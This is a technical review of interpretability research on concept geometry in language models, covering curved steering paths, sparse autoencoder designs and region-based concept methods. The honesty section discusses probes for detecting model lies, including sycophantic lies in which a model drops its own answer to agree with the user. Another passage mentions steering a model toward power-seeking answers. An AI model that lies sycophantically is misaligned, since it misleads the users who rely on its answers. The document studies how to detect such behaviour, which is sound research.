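The main evidence that the curve matters for behaviour is that the density metric, which depends only on activations, agrees with the pullback metric, which depends on outputs. Steering then means choosing a metric instead of a direction.

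### How much of the difference comes from curvature?

The correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look, because for letters and ages both curves were fitted using the known order of the values. Two curves that pass through the same 91 ages in the same order have similar distances between most pairs of ages, even if the individual steps differ. The energy results are stronger evidence because they come from interventions.

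But the two interventions also differ in how much of the activation they replace. The curved path replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight path replaced the whole activation. Some of the extra energy could therefore come from losing other information about the prompt. A straight path within the same 64 components would be a fairer comparison.

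The curved path also passes through the average activations for all the values in between, such as Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday, so it isn't surprising that the model answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" along the way. A useful control would be a path of short straight lines through the same averages. If that path had the same energy as the curved one, the advantage would come from visiting the values in order, not from the smooth curve between them.

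The reverse test avoids this problem because the search had no access to the activation curve. But for months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty that favoured a bent path. It kept the activation's length close to a value that changed steadily from the length at one end to the length at the other, and points on a straight line between two vectors are never longer than this and usually shorter. The researchers used no penalty for days, and the path found there still matched the curve much better than the straight line did.

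Both paths start and end at the same averages, so the results are of little use to someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday. The researchers also didn't test the usual kind of steering, which adds a fixed vector to whatever activation the prompt produces. Instead, they replaced activations with points on a path between averages, which requires labels for every value in advance. They chose tasks whose answer is the concept itself, and a layer near the output, where we would expect activations and outputs to have similar geometry.

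### Curved steering with two labels

A method that needs only two groups of examples could apply to less orderly concepts. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes one based on polynomial kernel PCA, which adds products of the original coordinates and then finds principal components. A straight line in this larger space corresponds to a curve in activation space. The method converts an activation to the new coordinates, moves it along the difference between the two group averages and converts it back. It then restores the part of the activation that the conversion lost.

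Across eight behaviours and traits in two small models, curveball steering had a larger effect than adding the ordinary mean difference in 10 of the 16 comparisons, a smaller effect in five, and the same effect in one. In Llama-3.2-1B, curveball steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the mean difference. But the mean difference raised that model's rudeness score by 86 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 26 for curveball steering.

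It isn't clear that curvature explains the wins. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the mean difference changed each of the four behaviours by less than 3 points, so the pushes may have been too weak. A strength of 5 can mean different distances in the two spaces, and the comparison didn't match the methods for side effects. In tests on artificial spheres, the curved method had its clearest advantage when the radius was below about 1.25, but those tests used pushes of up to 20, long enough for a straight push to overshoot the whole sphere.

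Raval and colleagues also offer a direct measure of curvature, the ratio of the distance along a learned surface to the straight-line distance. A ratio well above 1 is supposed to rule out a flat space. However, they measured the distance along the surface in units of activation space and the straight-line distance between an autoencoder's compressed codes. If the autoencoder's decoder multiplied every code by 10, the surface would be flat but the ratio would be 10.

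### Honesty

Honesty also seems to involve several directions, though it has no known order like that of the days. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes were barely better than guessing (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the user's expectations.

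A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them. So a general truth direction exists, even though a probe trained on one kind of statement may not find it. Ying and colleagues predicted almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98) how well a probe would transfer, using a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A · *w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)

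This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same activations. It doesn't depend on how we scale the axes, unlike the ordinary cosine, which predicted transfer much less well (*R*² = 0.56).

They then looked for further truth directions by training a probe on all the data, removing its direction and training another. The first five directions all worked across domains. That doesn't prove that truth has five general dimensions, because removing a probe's direction doesn't equalise the class averages. In the earlier example of positive and negative reviews, sentiment is a single shift of (4, 1), but a second probe perpendicular to the best one still reaches an AUROC of 0.76 after the best probe's direction is removed.

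The domain-specific directions are better evidence. After removing four general directions, the researchers could still train an accurate probe for each domain, and these probes performed close to chance on the other domains. This is consistent with false statements differing from true ones by a shift shared across domains plus another specific to each domain. Such a structure has several dimensions but is flat, and none of these results requires a curved one.

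For lie detection, the probe's training data therefore seems to matter more than whether the probe is curved. The model's own training also matters. Probes trained on four kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 after further training turned it into a chat model. The general direction was a poor choice for steering because it slightly reduced the model's confidence in correct answers, while domain-specific directions increased it.

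Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their account on concepts such as sycophancy or refusal. A first test could use an aspect of honesty that comes in degrees, such as a model's confidence in its statements. Researchers could average the activations for statements that the model considers 10%, 50% and 90% likely, then steer to the midpoint between the 10% and 90% averages. If the model behaved as though it were about 50% confident, one direction would be enough for this aspect of honesty. If it instead jumped between certainty and denial, while steering to the 50% average produced roughly 50% confidence, there would be a reason to fit a curve.

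## Which concepts can a sparse autoencoder find?

Unlike curve fitting, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels, so it could find concepts nobody thought to look for. But the formula that determines which atoms are active makes some concepts easy to find and others impossible to isolate with a single atom.

### Where an atom can be active

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder gives atom *i* a score, *vᵢ* = *wᵢ*·*h* + *bᵢ*, and a function *g* turns the list of scores *v* into the list of weights *z*. The decoder rebuilds the activation as *ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*, where *dᵢ* is atom *i* and *c* is a constant offset. Training minimises

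‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λR*(*z*)

where the penalty *R* is usually the sum of the weights or the number of weights above zero. The TopK design needs no penalty, because it keeps only the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero.

Hindupur and colleagues describe *g* as a projection, meaning that it replaces the scores with the nearest list in an allowed set. The designs differ mainly in that set. ReLU allows any list without negative numbers, so it turns the scores (3, 1, −2) into (3, 1, 0). TopK also limits the list to *k* non-zero entries, so with *k* = 1 it gives (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU keeps a score only if the score exceeds a threshold *θ*. JumpReLU equals a shifted ReLU plus *θ* times a step function, and the step function is a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

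In a ReLU autoencoder, atom *i* is active wherever *wᵢ*·*h* + *bᵢ* > 0, which is one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). JumpReLU's threshold only moves the boundary, so both designs need concepts that a linear threshold can separate.

A TopK atom is active if fewer than *k* other atoms have higher scores. Each comparison, *wᵢ*·*h* > *wⱼ*·*h*, defines a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The activations that share the same top *k* atoms form a hyperpyramid, a many-dimensional pyramid, with its tip at the origin. An atom's active region is the union of all the hyperpyramids whose top *k* include it. Doubling *h* doubles every score without changing the ranking, so the activation's length doesn't affect which atoms are active. The design therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also assumes that they all have the same number of dimensions, because every input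 activates *k* atoms, whether its concept has one dimension or 50.

### Concepts that break these assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first assumption with six clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. The clusters are spaced 60° apart around the origin, at distances that alternate between 1 and 3. The three inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer three, so any half-plane that contains an inner centre also contains at least one outer centre.

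Each atom was scored by F1, which is 1 if the atom is active on exactly the points of one cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. A half-plane that covers one inner and one outer cluster could score about 0.67, so the flat boundary explains most of the shortfall but not all of it.

TopK should have found both kinds of cluster, since all six clusters differ in angle, but its atoms did only moderately well on either kind. This may be because the researchers set *k*, the number of active atoms allowed per point, to at least four. Two atoms are enough to span a plane, so there was little pressure for each atom to specialise.

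The test of the second assumption used five clusters with the same total variance, which filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more atoms for clusters with more dimensions, and usually explained more than 80% of the variance in all five.

### An encoder based on distance

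Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an alternative that avoids both assumptions. Its scores are −*a*‖*h* − *wᵢ*‖², where *wᵢ* is now a landmark in activation space and *a* sets how quickly the score falls with distance. SpaDE projects the scores onto lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 by shifting every score by the same amount and setting negative results to zero. The list can have any number of non-zero entries, so a concept with many dimensions can use more atoms.

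SpaDE can isolate the "no day" cell at the centre of the circle of days, which a half-space cannot. Suppose it has a landmark at each of the seven days and one at the origin, with *a* = 2. For an activation at the origin, the "no day" landmark scores 0 and every day scores −2. Adding 1 to each score and setting negative results to zero gives a weight of 1 on "no day" and 0 on every day. An activation at Wednesday gets a weight of 1 on Wednesday alone, and an activation halfway between Wednesday and the origin gets a weight of 0.5 on both Wednesday and "no day".

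In the six-cluster test, SpaDE had atoms with a perfect F1 score on both kinds of cluster. In the activations of the image model DINOv2, it also perfectly matched a few classes of photographs, such as French horns and petrol pumps. But a method based on distance should find compact, well-separated clusters, and Hindupur and colleagues considered only concepts that exclude one another. They also warn that SpaDE can split a concept into needlessly specialised atoms.

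### Concepts that add together

Most activations contain several concepts at once. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire model an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

*h* = Σ *fᵢ*(*mᵢ*), summed over the few concepts present

Here *mᵢ* is a position on the manifold of concept *i*, such as Wednesday on the circle of days, and *fᵢ* maps that position into activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the strong form of the linear hypothesis.

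SpaDE has trouble with activations that are sums of several concepts. An activation for "a Wednesday in March" is a point on the circle of days plus a point on the circle of months, so a landmark close to it is far from both circles. Bhalla and colleagues prove that a landmark close to such a sum must be separated from each concept's manifold by about the size of the other concept's contribution. Covering all the combinations of day and month could take 7 × 12 = 84 landmarks, whereas a method that adds atoms needs at most 7 + 12 = 19. When they trained SpaDE on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, it explained about 62% of the variance, while the standard designs explained at least 84%.

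For those standard designs, they define what it means to capture a manifold. A fixed group *S* of at most *k* atoms must rebuild every point *h* on the manifold to within a small error *ε*:

‖*h* − Σ *zᵢ*(*h*)*dᵢ*‖ ≤ *ε*, summed over the atoms in *S*

where *k* is the dimension of the flat subspace that contains the manifold. Their subspace-recovery theorem gives conditions for this. Suppose exactly *k* atoms span that subspace, and the largest cosine between any two atoms, ignoring its sign, is *μ* < 1/(2*k* − 1). If the autoencoder rebuilds the manifold with an error of at most *λ*, then those *k* atoms capture it to within a constant multiple of *λ*. The reason is that when atoms barely overlap, any other short combination that gives the same activation can put almost no weight outside the group.

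The theorem shows that capture is possible, but its conditions are hard to meet, so it gives little reason to expect it. For a circle, *k* is 2, so no two atoms anywhere in the list may have a cosine of 1/3 or more, and lists with tens of thousands of atoms contain much closer pairs. The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder that searches for the best few atoms and can give them negative weights, which standard autoencoders can't do.

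An autoencoder that doesn't capture a manifold can tile it in two ways. In **shattering**, each atom covers its own stretch and is active almost alone, for example with one atom for each day. In **dilution**, many atoms cover overlapping stretches and several are active at every point, so the group has many more atoms than the subspace requires.

### From artificial shapes to Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first looked for these outcomes in data where they knew which shapes were present. They took eight types of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), made six versions of each, and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. They rescaled the shapes to the same average size so that none would dominate the loss. Each of the two million training points was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little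 noise. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms, with *k* ranging from 3 to 25.

On the same data, changing only *k* changed how the atoms represented the shapes. At low *k*, unrelated shapes shared atoms. At intermediate *k*, compact groups of atoms each spanned a single shape, and at high *k*, each shape was diluted across redundant atoms. Capture, measured by how much of a shape could be rebuilt from the few atoms that best explained it, peaked near *k* = 4, but the groups were most clearly separated at *k* = 8–16. The second range makes more sense, because the subspaces of four random shapes together have 10.5 dimensions on average, and four atoms can't span that many.

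They studied nine concepts at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, including days, years, colours, temperatures and ages. They trained autoencoders of five designs with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. No design captured the concepts compactly. All showed dilution, in which the explained variance kept rising as they added atoms and levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions the concept needed. But individual atoms were selective. For example, different atoms dominated around different days, and the borders between them depended on the autoencoder's design, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis predicts.

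The years are harder to describe as a tiled curve. Most of the autoencoders had some atoms that were active every ten years, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. An atom active in 1904, 1914 and 1924 doesn't cover one stretch of a timeline, so it seems to represent the last digit as a separate concept that combines with the decade to give the year.

### Which atoms belong together?

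If an autoencoder spreads a concept over many atoms, researchers have to work out which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circles by grouping atoms that point in similar directions. This method can miss groups, because the atoms that capture a plane may be perpendicular to each other.

Bhalla and colleagues used patterns of activity instead. Simple correlations can mislead, since two atoms may be correlated only because a third is correlated with both. To separate direct links from indirect ones, they fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

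exp(Σ *Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* + Σ *bᵢsᵢ*)

where *sᵢ* is 1 if atom *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. The *bᵢ* account for how often each atom is active. The coupling *Jᵢⱼ* is positive if two atoms tend to be active together beyond what the other atoms explain, and negative if they exclude each other. Capture should give positive couplings within a group, shattering should give negative ones, and dilution a mixture.

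On the artificial shapes, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true shapes at intermediate *k*. For Llama, the researchers took the three best atoms for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperatures) and tested which measures grouped the nine atoms by concept. The Ising couplings did, but the cosine between atoms and the correlation of their activity did not. The probability that one atom is active when another is active worked about as well as the couplings, so this simpler measure may be enough.

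The full search, run without labels, found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had specified, which followed the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The paper recommends using such groups to generate hypotheses, because atoms with mixed roles blur the couplings.

### Do curves use up the atoms?

Michaud and colleagues worry that common curves could use up the atoms. Whether this happens depends on how much each extra atom helps. Suppose *n* atoms, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, rebuild every point exactly, using the two atoms nearest to that point. The two weights then add up to tan(π/*n*)/(π/*n*) on average, which is 1.27 for four atoms, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. The sum can't fall below 1, so each further atom helps less. This fits their experiment on a circle, where the loss levelled off only after dozens of atoms.

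They then asked how an autoencoder with *N* atoms should divide them among concepts. If concept *i* occurs with frequency *pᵢ* and has loss *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*) when it gets *nᵢ* atoms, the total loss is Σ *pᵢLᵢ*(*nᵢ*). Yes-or-no concepts need only one atom each, so the autoencoder should cover the *N* most common ones. This changes for curved concepts if their loss keeps falling as they get more atoms. Suppose *pᵢ* is proportional to *i*^−(1+*α*) and *Lᵢ*(*n*) to *n*^−*β*. At the best division, one more atom would reduce the total loss by the same amount whichever concept got it, which makes *nᵢ* proportional to *pᵢ*^(1/(1+*β*)). The number of concepts found then grows in proportion to *N* if *β* is larger than *α*, but only as *N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*)) if *β* is smaller, because the common curves take most of the new atoms. In a simulation with a single curved concept and a small *β*, an autoencoder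 with 100 million atoms found only 3 million concepts.

It is unclear whether real autoencoders are in this situation. Michaud and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.5–0.7 from how often atoms are active in Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders from Google. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + *α*), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make *α* negative and rule out the harmful case. Atoms also may not correspond one to one with concepts, so their frequencies are a poor guide to *α*.

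The value of *β* depends on the shape. For hollow spheres in 6–8 dimensions it was about 0.05, and the loss hadn't levelled off at 10,000 atoms. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension.

The half-spaces would explain this. A ReLU atom that covers 30° on either side of its direction at radius 1 covers 64° on either side at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5, so narrow tiles work at only one radius. The circle of days in language models varies in radius, which should make tiling less likely with ReLU and JumpReLU, the two designs tested. TopK ranks atoms by angle, so it may still tile a circle whose radius varies.

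They also looked for crowded atoms in Gemma Scope. Few atoms had a near-duplicate. In the one autoencoder they examined closely, the duplicates of the most crowded atoms were never active. This is evidence against tiling with thousands of atoms, but not against the milder dilution in Llama.

### An account without curves

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes the opposite, that every representation is a sum of at most *K* one-dimensional features from a fixed list. It proves that this list is essentially unique if all combinations of features occur. Any shorter list that describes the same activations exactly must sometimes use at least 2*K* features at once. For example, if a list replaced "tree" and "sidewalk" with a single entry for a tree by a sidewalk, describing a tree alone would take that entry plus another for "no sidewalk".

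An autoencoder with too few atoms can't learn every feature. Peng and colleagues prove that it should still learn the most common ones, those whose frequency *pᵢ* is at least *C*·*T*(*m*), where *C* is a constant and *T*(*m*) is the combined frequency of all features after the *m* most common. This agrees with Michaud and colleagues' result for yes-or-no concepts, but the guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features guaranteed grows only as the square root of *m*. In simulations, autoencoders recovered far more.

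The theory predicts that features in small autoencoders will reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom versions had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger version.

That figure alone doesn't rule out tiling, because a finer set of tiles still contains an atom close to each old one. Matching atoms by their activity is a better test. If activity is treated as on or off and an atom's arc shrinks to a third of its width, the correlation between its old and new activity can't exceed about 0.58. When a match required a correlation of 0.7, 60% of atoms in one model and 66% in the other still had a match in every larger autoencoder. Larger autoencoders also kept about as many broad features and added rarer ones, whereas clusters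 from a standard clustering method only became smaller.

Autoencoders trained on different collections of text also shared 26–59% of their atoms, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Many atoms still had no match, and Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the predictions on a language model's internal layers.

Their account also explains why broad concepts sometimes disappear as autoencoders grow. With one atom for pets, an autoencoder learns "pet". With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no atom is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The atoms for words beginning with "a" followed this pattern. The table shows how often the atom for "a" was active on words with four different beginnings.

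| Atoms in the autoencoder | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active atoms per text as the largest one, so the concept's shape did not cause it.

Peng and colleagues argue that correlated activity is enough to produce a curve in the activations, even if the features' directions are unrelated. For example, if "late on Wednesday" activates the features for both Wednesday and Thursday, the activations trace a loop through seven perpendicular directions. On this view, the days are seven concepts, and the curve shows which of them occur together.

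### Does curvature explain the known complaints?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain three common complaints about sparse autoencoders: different training runs produce different atoms, steering with a single atom works poorly, and automatic labels for atoms are often bad.

They have some evidence on the first point. When they compared autoencoders, the atoms matched poorly in direction and in activity on random text, but well in activity on a particular manifold. However, these autoencoders differed in design. They didn't compare runs that differ only in their random starting point, which the complaint is about. Any two autoencoders that rebuild a concept accurately should also preserve its layout, whether it is curved or flat.

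Flat concepts can produce unstable atoms too. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that the non-negative sums of a set of atoms form a cone, and that many sets of atoms can rebuild the same activations equally well. For example, if all activations in a plane lie between 20° and 70°, atoms at 0° and 90° can rebuild them perfectly, and so can atoms at 10° and 80°. Researchers could test the role of curvature by training the same design several times and checking whether atoms for days and colours vary more between runs than atoms for yes-or-no concepts.

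The link to steering is an untested explanation. Repeatedly adding one atom does push an activation off a curve, as with the Wednesday vector on the circle of days. But Bhalla and colleagues steered between average activations for neighbouring values, and didn't compare this with steering by single atoms.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) offer a different reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed each atom they tested from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts and recorded how the scores for the next word changed. The changes for a given atom rarely followed one direction. For atoms linked to facts, such as a city's country, they often lay in a space of a few dimensions, but for atoms used in copying or following a rule from the prompt, they were mostly scattered. Scattered changes make sense for an atom that helps the model copy a word,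 because the word differs between prompts. Later layers can also turn the same edit into different outputs, even if the concept lies along a straight line.

None of these studies tested the link to labels by scoring the labels. An atom that covers one stretch of the week may be labeled "Wednesday", which is accurate but doesn't show that the atom is part of a circle. Dilution could make labels worse still, because several atoms with overlapping roles may each lack a simple description.

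Having too few atoms can also make labels poor. In one of Peng and colleagues' 4,096-atom autoencoders, a single atom was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In the version with 131,072 atoms, each of the three had its own atom.

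## Can concepts be described as regions?

Each atom in a sparse autoencoder is active in some region of activation space, but the autoencoder still describes an activation as a sum of atoms. Other methods treat the region itself as the concept, so whether an activation belongs to a concept depends on where it lies. These methods differ mainly in whether they derive the boundaries from a researcher's labels, the network's weights or the way activations cluster.

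### Boundaries from labels

A linear probe with a threshold cuts activation space into two half-spaces. This fails when a concept occurs in several separate places. *Concept Activation Regions* gives the example of an image classifier that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The network can do this without putting the two striped animals on the same side of a flat boundary. Suppose tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear threshold can separate any one animal from the other three, but not the striped animals from the plain ones.

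The paper instead compares a point with labelled examples, using a score it calls concept density:

*ρ*(*h*) = average of *κ*(*h*, *p*) over examples *p* with the concept − average of *κ*(*h*, *n*) over examples *n* without it

Here *κ* is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. With *κ* = exp(−distance²), tigers and zebras score about 0.48, and lions and cows about −0.48. The region where the score is positive therefore contains both striped animals, although they are far apart. In practice, the method fits a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples to draw a similar boundary.

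If *κ* is the dot product, the score is *h*·Δ, where Δ is the mean difference. In this example Δ is zero, so the score is zero for every *h* and can't separate anything. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) similarly notes that the classifier reduces to an ordinary concept vector when the kernel is linear. A direction with a threshold is therefore a special case of these regions.

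The more general regions also need a stronger assumption about geometry. With a kernel based on distance, the method gives the same results after a rotation, reflection or shift of activation space, but stretching one axis can change them. A half-space, by contrast, stays a half-space under any invertible linear transformation.

### Boundaries from the network's weights

In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed describing a neural network by the regions it creates. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary and a linear function of its inputs on the other. Together, the neurons divide the network's input space into polytopes, which are cells with flat sides. Within a polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the whole network is a single affine map, which multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant.

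For example, suppose the toy layer feeds two neurons, which compute max(0, *h*₁ − 2.5) and max(0, *h*₂ − 2.5). They divide the layer's space into four polytopes, each with a code that records which neurons are on. "Film", at (2, 0), has the code 00 and produces (0, 0). "Wonderful film", at (5, 4), has the code 11 and produces (2.5, 1.5). If we double "film" to (4, 0), the first neuron switches on and the code becomes 10.

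This is a problem for the view that length only measures a concept's strength. Doubling "wonderful film" gives (7.5, 5.5), which points in a different direction from (2.5, 1.5). In a real image classifier, scaling up the activation for a cougar made the network classify the cougar as a cheetah.

A large network has far too many polytopes for each to be a concept. Black and colleagues suggest that a concept is a group of neighbouring polytopes. Two polytopes that share a side differ in only one neuron, so they usually transform activations in similar ways.

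They tested this on the image classifier InceptionV1 and on GPT-2. Most clusters of activations had a single recognisable meaning, such as one kind of animal or strings of DNA, and clustering the codes also grouped examples by meaning. In InceptionV1, the boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and this difference was more robust in later layers.

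Another prediction mostly failed. If polytopes determine meaning, scaling an activation should change the predicted class where the activation crosses many polytope boundaries. Black and colleagues found that boundaries were densest when they scaled activations down, but the class often changed when they scaled activations up, where boundaries were sparse. Many directions also kept the same meaning across polytopes. The researchers were unsure whether the polytope account was worth its complexity, since it would add little if networks mostly use directions.

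Polytopes also seem too small to explain the plateaus in a model's output. Initial results in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* suggest that the regions where the output barely changes are much larger than polytopes, so crossing a single polytope boundary probably has little effect on the output.

### Boundaries from clusters

*From Directions to Regions* finds regions from activations alone, without labels. It uses a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model from the 1990s, which assumes that each activation comes from one of *K* regions. If it comes from region *k*, then

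*h* = *μₖ* + *Wₖz* + *ε*

where *μₖ* is the region's centre, the columns of *Wₖ* are a few directions along which activations in that region vary, *z* contains the coordinates along them, and *ε* is noise. The coordinates *z* follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The noise is independent in each dimension, with variances in a diagonal matrix Ψ that all regions share. Each region is thus a Gaussian cloud with covariance *WₖWₖ*ᵀ + Ψ.

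The researchers fitted 12 of these mixtures in total, using two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. They fitted each one to 100 million activations, starting from the centres found by *k*-means, a standard clustering method. They then adjusted the centres, directions, noise and region frequencies to make the activations as probable as possible.

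To decompose an activation, the method calculates the probability that it came from each region. It then estimates the coordinates within a region as

*ẑ* = (*I* + *W*ᵀΨ⁻¹*W*)⁻¹*W*ᵀΨ⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)

Suppose a region has its centre at (4, 2), a single direction (0, 2), and noise with variance 1 in both coordinates. An activation at (4.5, 5) differs from the centre by (0.5, 3). The formula gives *ẑ* = 6/5 = 1.2, so the offset within the region is (0, 2.4) and the remaining (0.5, 0.6) counts as noise. The offset is shorter than 3 because some of the distance along the direction is probably noise too.

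One of the Llama regions covers film and television genres. Moving toward its centre makes words such as "thriller" and "comedy" more likely, and moving along one of its directions does the same for a narrower group, such as "detective" and "spy" or "sitcom" and "television".

### Moving to a place or along a direction

The method offers two interventions. The first moves an activation *h* part of the way toward a centre *μ*, giving (1 − *α*)*h* + *αμ*. With *μ* = (4, 2) and *α* = 0.4, an activation at (2, 0) moves to (2.8, 0.8) and one at (9, −3) moves to (7, −1). The first shifts by (0.8, 0.8) and the second by (−2, 2), so the direction depends on the starting point. Both activations end up 40% closer to the centre and to each other, so some of what distinguished them is lost.

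The second intervention adds an offset *Wv* to the activation, which is ordinary steering with a vector learned from one region. With *W* = (0, 2) and *v* = 1.5, it adds (0, 3) to every activation, so (2, 0) becomes (2, 3) and (9, −3) becomes (9, 0).

The researchers compared the first intervention with other steering methods by having each model continue the phrase "I think that". A language model graded the results for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. Moving toward centres had a median score roughly twice that of autoencoder atoms in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although it did worse at Llama's layer 8. It also beat mean differences in most settings. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than any of these methods, as did ReFT-r1, a steering method trained with labels.

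However, the two unsupervised methods steered toward different concepts, because the researchers sampled 250 centres and 250 atoms and graded each against its own description. Centres of common clusters may represent concepts that are easier to express than those of random atoms. The mean differences don't settle this because they used the atoms' descriptions. Computing mean differences for the centres' descriptions would make the comparison fairer.

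The researchers also tried adding a centre to the activation as if it were a steering vector. The average score fell from 0.24 to 0.12, which they take as evidence that a centre represents a position. But the first intervention can be rewritten as

(1 − *α*)*h* + *αμ* = (1 − *α*)[*h* + (*α*/(1 − *α*))*μ*]

So moving toward a centre gives a shorter activation with the same direction as adding the centre at a suitable strength. Layers in these models rescale their input before using it, so an activation's length affects how much later layers' additions count, and much of the difference in scores may come from this. Adding the centre and then rescaling the result to the same length would test this.

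### Do the regions matter?

A second set of experiments tested whether the method can isolate a variable a model uses, such as a place's continent, and change the model's answer by intervening on it. The table shows accuracy in Gemma-2-2B. DAS learns a subspace from labelled examples, and PCA uses principal components.

| Variable | Autoencoder | PCA | Mixture of regions | Centres only | One region for all activations | DAS |
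|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 72% | 70% | 86% | 86% | Same as the mixture | 84% |
| Language | 59% | 56% | 64% | 64% | Same as the mixture | 70% |
| Country | 56% | 53% | 60% | 59% | Same as the mixture | 68% |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 65% | 78% | 80% | 39% | 35% | 92% |

For facts about places, a single region with one flat subspace did as well as the full mixture. The mixture's advantage over autoencoders on these tasks therefore doesn't come from dividing the space into regions. It may come partly from the data, because the researchers fitted the mixtures to the benchmark's training examples, while the autoencoders were trained on general text.

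For the position of the right answer, the mixture may have done well because it had more directions, not because the concept is made of regions. Neither the centres nor a single region was enough, but the single region had at most 50 directions in total, whereas the mixture had at least 25 in each of 100 or more regions. PCA, which also assumes one flat space, reached 78% in Gemma with more directions to choose from. In Llama, it beat the mixture by 74% to 71%.

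If regions matter, a direction learned in one region should have its meaning only there. The researchers report that adding a region's directions to activations outside it often still promoted the expected topic. Their evidence is a set of selected examples, but it suggests that some of these directions keep their meaning across much of the space.

### What counts as one region?

Many of the regions correspond to words rather than ideas. As the number of regions increased, a growing share of Gemma's covered a single token or a narrow pattern, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. One narrow region in Llama contains uses of the word "National". Its directions distinguish contexts such as sports leagues and government committees, so the offset contains the more interesting information.

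Broad concepts have the opposite problem, because each covers several regions. The researchers compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. For 61% of the regions, at least one neighbour had the same theme, and for 20% all three did. Emotions, for example, occupy a neighbourhood with separate regions for happiness and surprise. Someone still has to decide which regions form one concept, as with the atoms of an autoencoder.

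The researcher also chooses *K*, and the results don't show a natural value for it. Steering didn't consistently improve with more regions. Reconstruction error fell less between 8,000 and 32,000 regions than between 1,000 and 8,000, but it was still falling in most layers.

Assigning each activation to one region also makes combinations such as "a Wednesday in March" awkward to represent, as it does for SpaDE's landmarks. Instead of 84 regions, one for each pair of day and month, a mixture could use seven regions for the days and represent the month as an offset within each. But it would have to learn the circle of months seven times, and nothing in the mixture links the seven copies as one concept.

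### Hierarchies from overlapping half-spaces

Overlapping regions avoid this problem. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) gives each attribute a direction and a threshold, which together define a half-space. It defines a concept as the intersection of its attributes' half-spaces.

Suppose animals with feathers have *h*₁ ≥ 0 and animals that hunt have *h*₂ ≥ 0. "Bird" is then the right half of the plane, and "bird of prey" is the upper right quarter. The quarter lies inside the half, so every bird of prey is a bird. Adding attributes makes a region smaller and the concept more specific. The "meet" of two concepts has all the attributes of both, while the "join" has only those they share. The concepts form a lattice, a hierarchy in which every pair has a meet and a join.

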